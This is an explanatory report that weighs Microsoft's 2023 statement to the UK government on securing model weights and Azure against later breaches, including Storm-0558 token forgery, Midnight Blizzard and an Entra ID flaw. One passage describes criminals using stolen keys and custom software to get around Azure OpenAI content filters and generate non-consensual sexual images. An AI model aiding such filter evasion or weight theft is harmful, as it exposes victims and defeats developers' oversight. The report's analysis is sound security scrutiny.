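# Microsoft's 2023 Bletchley statements on securing AI model weights and Azure, and its security record

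## What did Microsoft tell the UK government about protecting model weights and Azure?

In autumn 2023 the British government asked the leading AI companies to explain in writing how they kept their most advanced systems safe. Microsoft (2023) replied with *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a 24-page document dated 26 October. Two of its pages cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft's partner OpenAI was then using Azure to develop its frontier models, which were among the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Earlier that year a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had broken into email accounts on Microsoft's cloud. The intrusion was public by October, but the two pages do not mention it.

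### Model weights, and why Microsoft held OpenAI's

An AI model's weights are the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner, given suitable computers and a fairly small amount of code. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* pointed out that the high cost of training gives thieves a financial motive.

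Theft also ends the developer's control over how a model is used. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. OpenAI told a US government agency in a comment that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, those groups could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. OpenAI was writing about weights that a developer publishes on purpose, but a thief with a copy could do the same. The British government also worried that a thief might take a model before its developer had added any safeguards, which would mean that weights need protection from the start of training.

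In 2023 the frontier models Microsoft held were mainly OpenAI's, which OpenAI trained on Azure supercomputers. Microsoft ran the machines, sold access to the models through its Azure OpenAI Service and built them into products such as Bing Chat. In its reply to the British request, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up in 2021, which reviewed models above a certain capability before release. According to OpenAI, the board dealt only with deployment decisions, and neither company gave it a role in protecting weights.

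Microsoft asked that the two replies "be read together" for a full account of how the companies developed and deployed OpenAI's models. Together, they still leave custody of the weights unclear, because neither company said who held the encryption keys or whose approval an employee needed before copying a model.

### The British request

The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked for the policies in September, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published them on 27 October, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The final list has seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

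The request covered nine areas, one of which was "security controls including securing model weights". The others included testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated images and auditing training data. Companies answered voluntarily and chose how much detail to give.

### The security section, claim by claim

Microsoft began with its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of rules that all its products must follow. The rules require threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone might attack a product, then plan and measure defences. Microsoft had updated this requirement to cover threats specific to AI. It also cited its earlier work, including a scale for rating the severity of flaws in AI systems and a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that it had helped the research organisation MITRE and others create. A central team under the company's chief information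 security officer helped enforce the rules.

The measures Microsoft listed for what it called its AI environments were "strong identity and access control", monitoring for external and internal threats, rapid incident response, and continuous checks such as simulated attack path analysis. In this analysis, defenders trace the steps an intruder could take from one weak point to something valuable. Microsoft gave no figures for these measures, such as how many people could reach a frontier model's weights or how often the simulated attacks succeeded.

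Microsoft devoted one sentence to the weights themselves, saying that it encrypted them at rest and in transit "where applicable" and applied stricter controls based on risk, for instance to highly capable models. It did not explain when encryption would not be applicable or what the stricter controls were.

Encryption at rest scrambles stored data, so a stolen disk is useless without the key, and encryption in transit scrambles data moving across a network, so someone tapping the line can't read it. Neither protects data in use, because a computer has to decrypt the weights and load them into its processors' memory to answer a question. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* later made the same point: weights "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", and an attacker who compromises the infrastructure that serves them may be able to steal them. Encryption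 at rest also does little to stop an intruder with a working login, because a storage system normally decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it. Much of the protection of weights therefore depends on identity and access control, which Microsoft covered in only a few words.

Microsoft gave more detail about the physical security of its datacentres. It said they had outer and inner perimeters, with tighter security at each level. Staff with an approved business need received access for a limited time under a "least privileged access policy", meaning no more access than the job requires. Microsoft also said it kept records of access requests and searched its data for anomalies. Its footnote for that statement links to a page on physical entry to datacentres, so the records seem to cover entry to buildings rather than access to files. A separate programme set security and privacy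 requirements for suppliers. These measures help protect against a burglar or a dishonest technician, but most of them would not affect an attacker who comes in over the network.

Elsewhere in the same document, Microsoft gave more detail about encrypting OpenAI models that customers had adapted with their own data. These could be encrypted twice at rest, once with Microsoft's AES-256 encryption (a widely used standard) and once with a key that the customer managed. Microsoft did not say how the original frontier weights were encrypted or who held the key.

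### Existing practice and promises

Nearly every sentence in the security section is in the present tense, so it reads as a description of measures already in place. The footnotes on datacentres, suppliers and networks link to pages describing Microsoft's practices, but those on AI environments and weights link to a list of commitments. Microsoft published that list in July 2023, alongside a joint set of commitments that seven companies made at the White House.

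In that July list, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it "will continue to employ" strong identity and access control, monitoring and simulated attacks, all of which it already used. For weights, it wrote instead that they "will be encrypted-at-rest and encrypted-in-transit", again "where applicable", with stricter controls for highly capable models. By October, Microsoft had changed "will be" to "are", and it cited the July promise in a footnote to support the new sentence.

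Microsoft may have started encrypting stored weights in those three months. More likely, it had been encrypting them all along and worded the July list loosely, given that it described AES-256 as the default for customers' adapted models. Either way, readers have only Microsoft's word that the weights are encrypted. *Progress with our AI commitments*, the blog post Microsoft published with the statement, lists two security improvements since July, which are closer links between the Security Development Lifecycle and the company's rules on responsible AI, and better guidance on threat modelling. It has nothing new on weights.

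In July, Microsoft promised that its monitoring would detect "unauthorized data access or exfiltration" (copying data out of a system). Exfiltration is the event that matters most for model weights, but the October section leaves out this promise and mentions only "holistic security monitoring".

The joint White House commitments were in some ways more specific. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces their text, which required companies to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". This included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" and running a robust insider threat detection programme, on a par with the protection of a company's most valuable secrets. Companies also had to store and work with the weights "in an appropriately secure environment". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version that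 eight more companies signed, uses the same language on weights. Microsoft's October section includes insider monitoring, but datacentre buildings are the only place where it explicitly applies the need-to-know principle.

The joint commitments also had a narrow scope. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that they explicitly targeted frontier models. The text of the commitments defined these as models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. The think tank CNAS (2023) concluded that the commitments did not apply to systems at or below GPT-4's level. The most valuable weights Microsoft was serving to customers that summer therefore fell outside the joint pledge. Microsoft's own promise to encrypt weights had no such threshold and was qualified only by the words "where applicable".

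### Comparison with the UK's list of practices

On 27 October the UK government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a long list of suggested good practices. It has eight headings on security. The table compares them with Microsoft's reply and gives examples of government suggestions that Microsoft did not address.

| UK heading | What Microsoft described | What it did not address |
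|---|---|---|
| Strong cyber security across AI systems, infrastructure and suppliers | Security Development Lifecycle, network defences, supplier programme | Results of any security evaluation |
| Knowing and protecting assets, including weights | Encryption; stricter controls for highly capable models | Version control, and a way back to a known safe state |
| Current understanding of security risks | AI threat modelling and staff training | Training for senior leaders |
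| Incident response plans | Rapid response and recovery | Training responders for AI incidents |
| Monitoring of system behaviour | Security monitoring; abuse monitoring on Azure OpenAI | Falling model performance as a sign of attack |
| Secure use by customers | Product documentation and flaw reporting, in other sections | Which security duties fall to the customer |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security managed together | Datacentre perimeters, time-limited entry, central security teams | A register of threats and risks |
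| Limits on insider risk | Insider threat monitoring | Screening staff according to their role |

Microsoft's reply included something relevant to every heading, and most of the gaps are matters of detail. Some may exist because the government's paper came out the day after the date on Microsoft's reply. The government also stressed that the paper was not policy that companies had to follow. A company may also have a control without describing it in public.

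Larger omissions make the reply hard to test. Microsoft did not say what kind of attacker its protection of weights was meant to withstand. Defences that stop a criminal gang may fail against an intelligence service. Microsoft mentioned teams that track "the most sophisticated adversaries", but it did not claim that the weights were safe from them. It also gave no measurable standard against which its later performance could be judged. The security section cites no outside verification, whereas OpenAI's reply, which was shorter on security, cited third-party audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

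The fourth omission is the protection of weights in use. The government's paper also leaves this out of its security practices, and it sets no measurable standard for securing weights. Microsoft could have satisfied every practice on the list without addressing the problem.

### How reviewers judged the reply

Within days, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published a scorecard. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' replies with the 42 practices in the government's paper. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people independently assigned and checked each score. A reply earned two points for meeting a practice, one for perhaps meeting it and none for failing to meet it, for a maximum of 84.

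The reviewers gave Microsoft 75%, a C on their scale. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Microsoft lost most of its points on capability scaling, where it had only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. The reviewers called its security controls "excellent". Their only reservation was that Microsoft should commit more strongly to protecting weights, through measures such as multi-party authorization, which prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone.

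The score measures how clearly a document matched a list, so "excellent" rates what Microsoft wrote. The reviewers described their work as a rapid review and did not inspect any systems.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, also had to rely on disclosures, scoring 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. On weights, they looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to relevant staff. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Microsoft scored above zero, so it had documented at least one of the three. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company might withhold such details for good security reasons. A low score therefore does not prove that the protection was missing, but the White House had created no mechanism to check.

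The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, was harsher about all the companies. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares judged none of the policies he reviewed close to adequate. Matthew Gray, who had read them more closely, thought Microsoft was concentrating on short-term security and wanted above all to run a datacentre for frontier models. He wrongly claimed that Microsoft never brought up biological risks; it had promised outside testing related to biosecurity for any highly capable models it might train itself. It is harder to answer his broader argument that, unless a company said something plainly foolish, a written policy gave a reviewer little to evaluate, and that a meaningful judgement would probably have to draw on the companies'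 track records.

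## What did the Storm-0558 intrusion show about those claims?

Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes on Microsoft's cloud in May and June 2023, and Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July. In August the US Secretary of Homeland Security announced that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts that studied major cyber incidents, would examine it. That review was under way when Microsoft wrote its October statement to the British government. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, dated 20 March 2024 and published on 2 April, is the fullest account of the intrusion.

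The intrusion shows how well Microsoft's identity controls and monitoring had worked on its cloud a few months before the company described that cloud in October. It can't show that Microsoft broke a promise made in October, because the intrusion came first.

### How the intruders got in

When someone logs in to a cloud mail service, an identity system issues an authentication token, a digital pass that names the user. The system signs the token with a secret signing key, and the mail service checks the signature against a matching public key. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge a token in another person's name, and the service will accept it. Microsoft (2023) described this technique, token forgery, in a technical analysis three days after the disclosure.

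Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft made in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. According to the Board, Microsoft's business identity system replaced its keys automatically, but staff had to replace keys in the older consumer system by hand. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to that manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams that a key in use was getting old.

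A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts at one shared address to help developers whose applications served both. Applications then had to check which kind of key had signed each token. Microsoft's code library confirmed that a signature was genuine but did not check the kind of key. When the company's mail developers switched to the shared address in 2022, they assumed the library made both checks, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). As a result, business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

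Another design flaw let the intruders exchange one token for new ones. The Board concluded that with the stolen key and the faulty check, Storm-0558 could get into almost any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

### The victims, and how the State Department noticed

Storm-0558 entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft had first estimated about 25 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

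The intruders also took an unknown number of emails from several UK organisations. Microsoft warned 63 prominent people in Britain whom it believed the group had targeted or compromised. It first reported three affected accounts to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and later found more victims.

The State Department discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. It went off several times on 16 June. It had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

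Microsoft initially suspected that the intruders were stealing valid tokens or passwords. British investigators followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that Storm-0558 was forging tokens. It says it blocked the key from business email the next day and finished replacing it on 29 June. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery two days later.

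Charging for the logs also limited what victims could learn afterwards. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for the Commerce Department but couldn't supply earlier records. It had first told the department that the intruders took data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June.

### Microsoft's account of the stolen key

When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Its main lead was an earlier break-in.

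In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an engineer there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked from the compromised device. The intruders captured a token and reused it to pose as the engineer on Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. They looked for documents about identity systems and Azure service management. Microsoft thinks this break-in probably led to the one in 2023, because it knows of no other break-in by the group on its network, but it has no direct evidence of a link.

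On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation linking the two events. It wrote that a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. A software fault had left the key in the snapshot. Staff had then moved the file from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which the engineer's account could reach. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft but called this "the most probable mechanism". It also said it had corrected the faults.

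Soon after publishing, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November. It published a correction only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about one. Microsoft had earlier told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause couldn't properly judge their own risk.

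After the correction, Microsoft still thought it most likely that operational errors had let the key out of its secure environment and that the intruders had then reached it through the engineer's account. Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises*, judged that without a crash dump the original explanation had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

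Microsoft's faulty account of the intrusion was still online, uncorrected, when the company sent its October statement. The Board does not say exactly when Microsoft realised the account was wrong, but "soon after" 6 September suggests that it probably knew by October. That weakens the case for taking Microsoft's other descriptions of its security on trust, including the one it gave the British government.

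### The Board's findings

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It gave seven grounds:

1. A series of avoidable errors by Microsoft allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. Microsoft did not detect the theft of the key itself and relied on a customer to report something odd.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
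4. Microsoft failed to spot the compromised laptop from the company it had bought before letting it connect to the corporate network.
5. Microsoft left its inaccurate public account uncorrected for months.
6. In a separate incident that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, hackers working for another state got into its corporate email, source code and internal systems.
7. So many essential services depend on Microsoft's products that the company must meet the highest standards.

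The last of these is a reason to judge Microsoft strictly rather than a failure, and the January incident was outside the Board's review. The Board accepted that any one failing might be understandable. It blamed Microsoft's culture because there were so many failings and some followed from deliberate choices, such as the decision to stop replacing keys without prioritizing an automated system to do it.

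Comparing Microsoft with its competitors makes it harder to accept the argument that a skilled state-backed group would have beaten any company. Google relied as far as possible on tokens that it recorded in a database when it issued them, so a forged token would have no matching record. It also replaced keys automatically where it could. Amazon Web Services gave each user separate credentials and signed each request so that it authorised only one specific action. Oracle required a separate pair of keys for each customer's area of its cloud. At Microsoft, one key could sign tokens for every consumer account and, because of the faulty check, for business accounts too.

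The Board learned of these practices from briefings by the companies, which compete with Microsoft, and did not report testing them. But the companies described specific designs, and the Board judged that each practice it later recommended would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Microsoft also had the same warning as the other major providers, which redesigned their identity systems in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google has since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind that campaign.

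The Board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors to take direct charge of security culture and publish a reform plan with specific dates. It also suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new cloud features until security had substantially improved.

The Board addressed other recommendations to all cloud providers. It said they should replace keys frequently and automatically, store them in isolated systems, keep records of access to each key for at least two years after it expires, and give customers security logs at no extra charge. It also asked providers to correct false public statements promptly. It asked the US cybersecurity agency CISA to check each year which of the recommended practices the major providers followed and to publish the results.

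### The October claims against the findings

In October Microsoft claimed "strong identity and access control" for its AI environments, and listed identity and access management among the measures protecting its cloud infrastructure. Its handling of the 2016 key had been a serious failure of identity control in that cloud. By October Microsoft had revoked the old consumer keys, issued new ones from better protected systems and corrected the code library, which fixed the faults it knew about. The claim may therefore have been fair for those particular controls at that date. But Microsoft did not know how the intruders had obtained the key, so it could not be sure that it had closed that route.

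The Affirmed Networks laptop is a simpler case. Access control has to cover devices as well as people, but Microsoft gave working credentials to an engineer whose laptop an intruder already controlled. Microsoft told the Board that it checks some acquisitions for signs of compromise, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal. Its October 2023 security section covered suppliers but did not mention companies it acquires. This failure was more than two years old by then, so it is weaker evidence about Microsoft's practice at that time.

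The intrusion most undercut Microsoft's claim of "holistic security monitoring." Microsoft wrote in July that a consumer key signing tokens for business accounts was "an obvious indicator" of the intruders, because none of its own systems signed tokens that way. Once its investigators knew what to look for, they could trace the group's requests across consumer and business systems. Before the State Department called, Microsoft had no alert that detected this pattern. It also kept some logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than the date it published.

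Microsoft has a better case on "rapid incident response". After it recognised the forged tokens, its staff worked overnight, gave the incident the highest urgency rating and drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key. The Board was told that Storm-0558 went back to phishing almost immediately after losing the key, which suggests that the fix worked. Microsoft was slower in the ten days before it recognised the forged tokens, and it held back information from CISA until it was more certain of the cause.

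### From mailboxes to model weights

The evidence so far concerns email and the consumer identity system. Microsoft's October claims also covered AI environments, which may have had stronger protection. Whether we can learn anything from the intrusion about the security of model weights depends on how a thief would get to them.

Exchange Online accepted Storm-0558's forged tokens and returned messages as it would have for the real users, so the intruders did not need to break the encryption on stored mail. For the same reason, encryption at rest would not normally protect model weights from an attacker who could pass as an authorised engineer.

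Attackers have used stolen identities to take stored files as well as email. Microsoft (2026) described how another group, Storm-2949, took over employees' accounts and copied files from their organisations' cloud storage. A RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues applied the same concern to AI. It identified 38 ways to attack model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* lists "Compromising Existing Credentials" as one of the nine.

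Azure offers some protection beyond the two kinds of encryption that Microsoft mentioned in October. The survey *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (2024) also lists confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data during processing. This can keep an intruder on the same machine from reading the weights in memory, but it would not necessarily stop someone whom the system accepts as an authorised user.

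This argument shows that a similar attack could expose weights, but not that Storm-0558's key could have opened the systems that held them. Microsoft found that the group had used the key only to read and copy email, and that "no other environment was impacted". It based this finding on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly. The search was easier because no legitimate Microsoft system was still using the key, so every token signed with it was suspect.

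*Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the security company Wiz, concluded that the key could have been used to forge tokens for many other applications, including SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and customers' own applications that offered a "login with Microsoft" option. Microsoft replied that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. That reply does not contradict Wiz's claim, which was about what the key could have done. The Board also found that the key could have given access to other Microsoft cloud applications, and reported that Microsoft believed Storm-0558 had chosen to limit the intrusion.

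Wiz found, however, that the key did not work on applications that used an older version of Microsoft's login system, or on "single-tenant" applications, which admit only accounts from one organisation. An internal store of model weights would plausibly be single-tenant, as it has no reason to accept consumer logins. This is a guess, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said how staff logged in to the systems that held the weights. The Board, Wiz and Microsoft did not connect the intrusion to those systems, and the Board's report does not mention AI models.

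An indirect route is easier to imagine, because engineers' emails and shared documents can contain passwords or describe how a system works. Storm-0558 had looked for material on Azure management and identity in 2021, and the Board considered it unresolved whether the group had obtained other keys or sensitive data. But the group's known targets in 2023 fit ordinary diplomatic espionage. A frontier model's weights are also far larger than a signing key, so defenders have a better chance of noticing someone copying them.

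The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights from any developer as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a theft of weights could be harder to detect than the theft of the key. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, which left traces that the State Department found. A thief running copied weights on private computers would leave no such traces.

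## Did other security failures reach Microsoft's AI systems or model weights?

About a month after Microsoft sent its October 2023 statement to the British government, Russian hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate network. They read executives' email and later accessed source code and internal systems. Neither Microsoft nor the US government has reported that the hackers took a frontier model's weights. But Microsoft's only explicit statement that it had no evidence of access to its AI systems dates from January 2024, a week into its investigation.

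### Midnight Blizzard

Midnight Blizzard, also called Cozy Bear, is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The group also carried out the earlier SolarWinds breach. On 19 January 2024 Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had got into its systems "beginning in late November 2023" and that Microsoft's security team had detected the attack on 12 January, six or seven weeks later.

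The hackers got in through an old account in a Microsoft test tenant (one organisation's separate area within a Microsoft cloud service). In a guide for other defenders, Microsoft (2024) said the account lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. The hackers guessed the password, making few enough attempts to avoid detection. They then found an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate environment and used it to give themselves access to staff mailboxes.

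Microsoft said the Midnight Blizzard hackers entered a "very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. The hackers copied some emails and attachments. At first they were looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself.

In January Microsoft wrote that it had no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. But on 8 March Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to gain further access, and that they had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, such as passwords and authentication keys.

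Microsoft's reassurance in March was also narrower. The company said it had found no evidence that "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" had been compromised, and it did not mention AI systems. That wording probably covers the Azure OpenAI Service, which customers use directly, but it doesn't clearly cover the machines on which OpenAI trained its models or the storage that held their weights. The change is not a sign that the hackers reached AI systems, because Microsoft may have been answering the question its customers cared about most.

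Bajak (2024) reports in *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* that a company spokesman would not describe the source code the hackers had accessed or say what they could now do with it. Microsoft was still trying to evict them, and it warned investors in its *Form 8-K/A*, a filing with the US financial regulator, that "further unauthorized access may occur".

Developers normally store model weights separately from source code, the instructions that programmers write, so an intruder who steals the code does not necessarily get the weights. But code can show an intruder where a company keeps valuable files and how its staff reach them, and programmers sometimes leave passwords in it. Storm-0558's theft of email had raised the possibility that intruders could use mailboxes to reach more valuable systems. Midnight Blizzard did this at Microsoft, reaching at least source code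 and some internal systems that the company did not name.

On 11 April, CISA (2024) made public an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, to federal civilian agencies whose emails with Microsoft the hackers had stolen. The directive called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk" and gave affected agencies until 30 April to work out what the hackers had taken, reset exposed passwords and keys, and check account logs for misuse. Agencies also had to secure the login tools for their most powerful Azure accounts.

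CISA wrote that the hackers were using login details from the emails to enter, or try to enter, the systems of Microsoft's customers. This is compatible with Microsoft's statement in March, because someone who logs in with a customer's real password can read that customer's files without compromising the cloud service itself.

The intrusion is most relevant to Microsoft's claim of strong identity and access control. It does not disprove that claim, which covered AI environments and cloud infrastructure, because the old test tenant may have been neither. Microsoft's explanation is more damaging, because it shows that the company's rules had evidently not reached some older systems. Microsoft said that if a team set up the same tenant in 2024, company policy would require multifactor authentication. It promised to apply its current rules to older systems at once, even if that disrupted its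 own business.

Storm-0558 had also relied on an old signing key, from 2016, that Microsoft had left working. In its October statement, Microsoft described its current requirements but did not say whether older systems met them or whether any of those systems connected to the AI environments. Microsoft's simulated attack path analysis is meant to find routes like the one from a forgotten account to an executive's mailbox.

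Microsoft's monitoring worked better than it had in 2023. The company discovered the Midnight Blizzard intrusion itself by examining records of mailbox activity, whereas it learned of Storm-0558 from a customer.

### The 38-terabyte exposure

Microsoft's AI researchers had meanwhile accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data. They had published open-source image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link to download them from Azure. The link opened the entire storage account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published on 18 September 2023, about five weeks before Microsoft's October statement. The data included backups of two employees' computers, where Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

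The researchers posted the link in July 2020, and in October 2021 its expiry date was extended to 2051. Microsoft disabled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) said the exposure had not put customer data or other internal services at risk. It also admitted that its scanning system had found the link, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. The failure therefore involved monitoring as well as access control.

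Neither company reported any frontier model weights in the account. The image models were already public, so nobody needed to steal them. But the link let visitors change files, and Wiz warned that an attacker could have put malicious code into the models that other researchers downloaded. Microsoft's sentence about encrypting weights did not address this kind of tampering.

The mistake also shows how someone could expose weights without breaking any encryption, because a valid storage link gives readable files to whoever holds it. Wiz noted that Azure did not record the creation of this type of link, so an administrator could not list them. A team that kept valuable weights in an ordinary storage account could make the same mistake. Microsoft's stricter controls for highly capable models, which it did not specify, may have prevented this.

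### Storm-2139 and shared responsibility

Criminals in the Storm-2139 group reached running AI models through the Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). They used login details that customers had left exposed in public sources, then resold the access. Microsoft discovered the abuse in July and August 2024 and filed a lawsuit that December, CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported.

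Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that the group had used stolen keys and custom software to "break into the computers" running the service and generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The break-in it described was abuse of the running service. A customer's key lets its holder send requests to a model and receive the results, but it doesn't provide a copy of the weights.

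Cloud companies divide security duties between themselves and their customers, which they call shared responsibility. For AI, Microsoft says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. It places the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model in what it calls the AI platform layer. Microsoft operates that layer for the Azure OpenAI Service, so it is responsible for protecting the original weights there, while customers protect their own keys and staff accounts. A company that rents Azure machines to run its own model takes on much more of the work, including controlling who can copy the weights.

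This division determines which incidents count as breaches of Microsoft. If a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password and copies files from that customer's tenant, Microsoft's own systems may have worked as designed. Storm-2949's thefts from organisations' cloud storage were of this kind. Storm-0558's victims were also customers, but that intrusion counts as a breach of Microsoft because the stolen key and the faulty check were Microsoft's.

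Responsibility is rarely easy to divide between a cloud company and its customers, because the company decides which protections are on by default and which security logs customers receive. In the Storm-2139 case, customers exposed their keys, and Microsoft's safeguards then failed to stop the group from making the images. The case most undercuts Microsoft's October 2023 statement to the British government that it built content filtering into the whole Azure OpenAI Service. The group had designed its software to get around such filters, and the complaint describes versions built for several other companies' AI services, so the weakness was not unique to Microsoft.

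### The Entra ID flaw

In July 2025 a Dutch security researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, found a flaw in Entra ID, the system that Microsoft's business customers use to manage logins. Microsoft's own services used special tokens to act on behalf of users, and an older part of Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema explained in *One Token to rule them all* that he could request a token in his own test tenant and use it to pose as an administrator in almost any other.

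The error resembled the one behind Storm-0558 in 2023, when Microsoft's mail service failed to check which kind of key had signed a token. This time, another service failed to check where a token belonged. Both failures undercut Microsoft's claim of strong identity control.

The flaw could have mattered more for weights than Storm-0558's key did. Wiz had found that the key didn't work on applications restricted to a single organisation, but the flaw Mollema found had no such limit, and an administrator can grant themselves access to everything a tenant stores in Azure. Mollema expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first an attacker would reach, because many of its consultants had guest accounts with customers. If the weights were in a storage account that Microsoft's ordinary administrators could open, an attacker might have reached them, but Microsoft may have kept them in a separate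 tenant or behind further checks.

Nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack. Mollema tested the steps only in his own tenants and reported the problem on 14 July. Microsoft released a fix three days later and told The Stack that it had found "no evidence of abuse". The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. CISA's entry in that record lists only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible.

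Microsoft's finding is weaker evidence than it would be for a well-monitored system. Mollema said that Microsoft created no log when it issued one of these tokens, and that an intruder could read a tenant's user directory without leaving a record there. Changes to accounts or permissions usually did leave a record, though it might look like an administrator's normal work. Microsoft could search internal data that customers never see, but it did not explain how far back that data went or what activity it would have shown. The vulnerability was serious and Microsoft fixed it quickly, with no known exposure of weights or of a running model.

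### Engineers in China

The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American workers with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered commands on the engineers' behalf. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the expertise to recognise a malicious command. Microsoft replied that its overseas staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that the arrangement followed government requirements. Days later it said teams in China would no longer provide technical assistance for the department's cloud.

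The escort arrangement bears on Microsoft's October claims about insider threats and least privileged access. An escort who can't understand a command provides little protection, even if the engineer who wrote it never accesses the system directly. ProPublica reported a risk to defence systems, but no theft of weights or misuse of an AI model. Microsoft did not say in its October statement where the people who maintained its AI environments worked, or whether it used escorts in those environments.

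### What is known about the weights

No public account of these cases reports a theft of frontier weights. Storm-2139 gained access to deployed models, and the storage link exposed private data alongside models that anyone could already download. Midnight Blizzard is harder to classify because Microsoft did not identify the internal systems the group entered.

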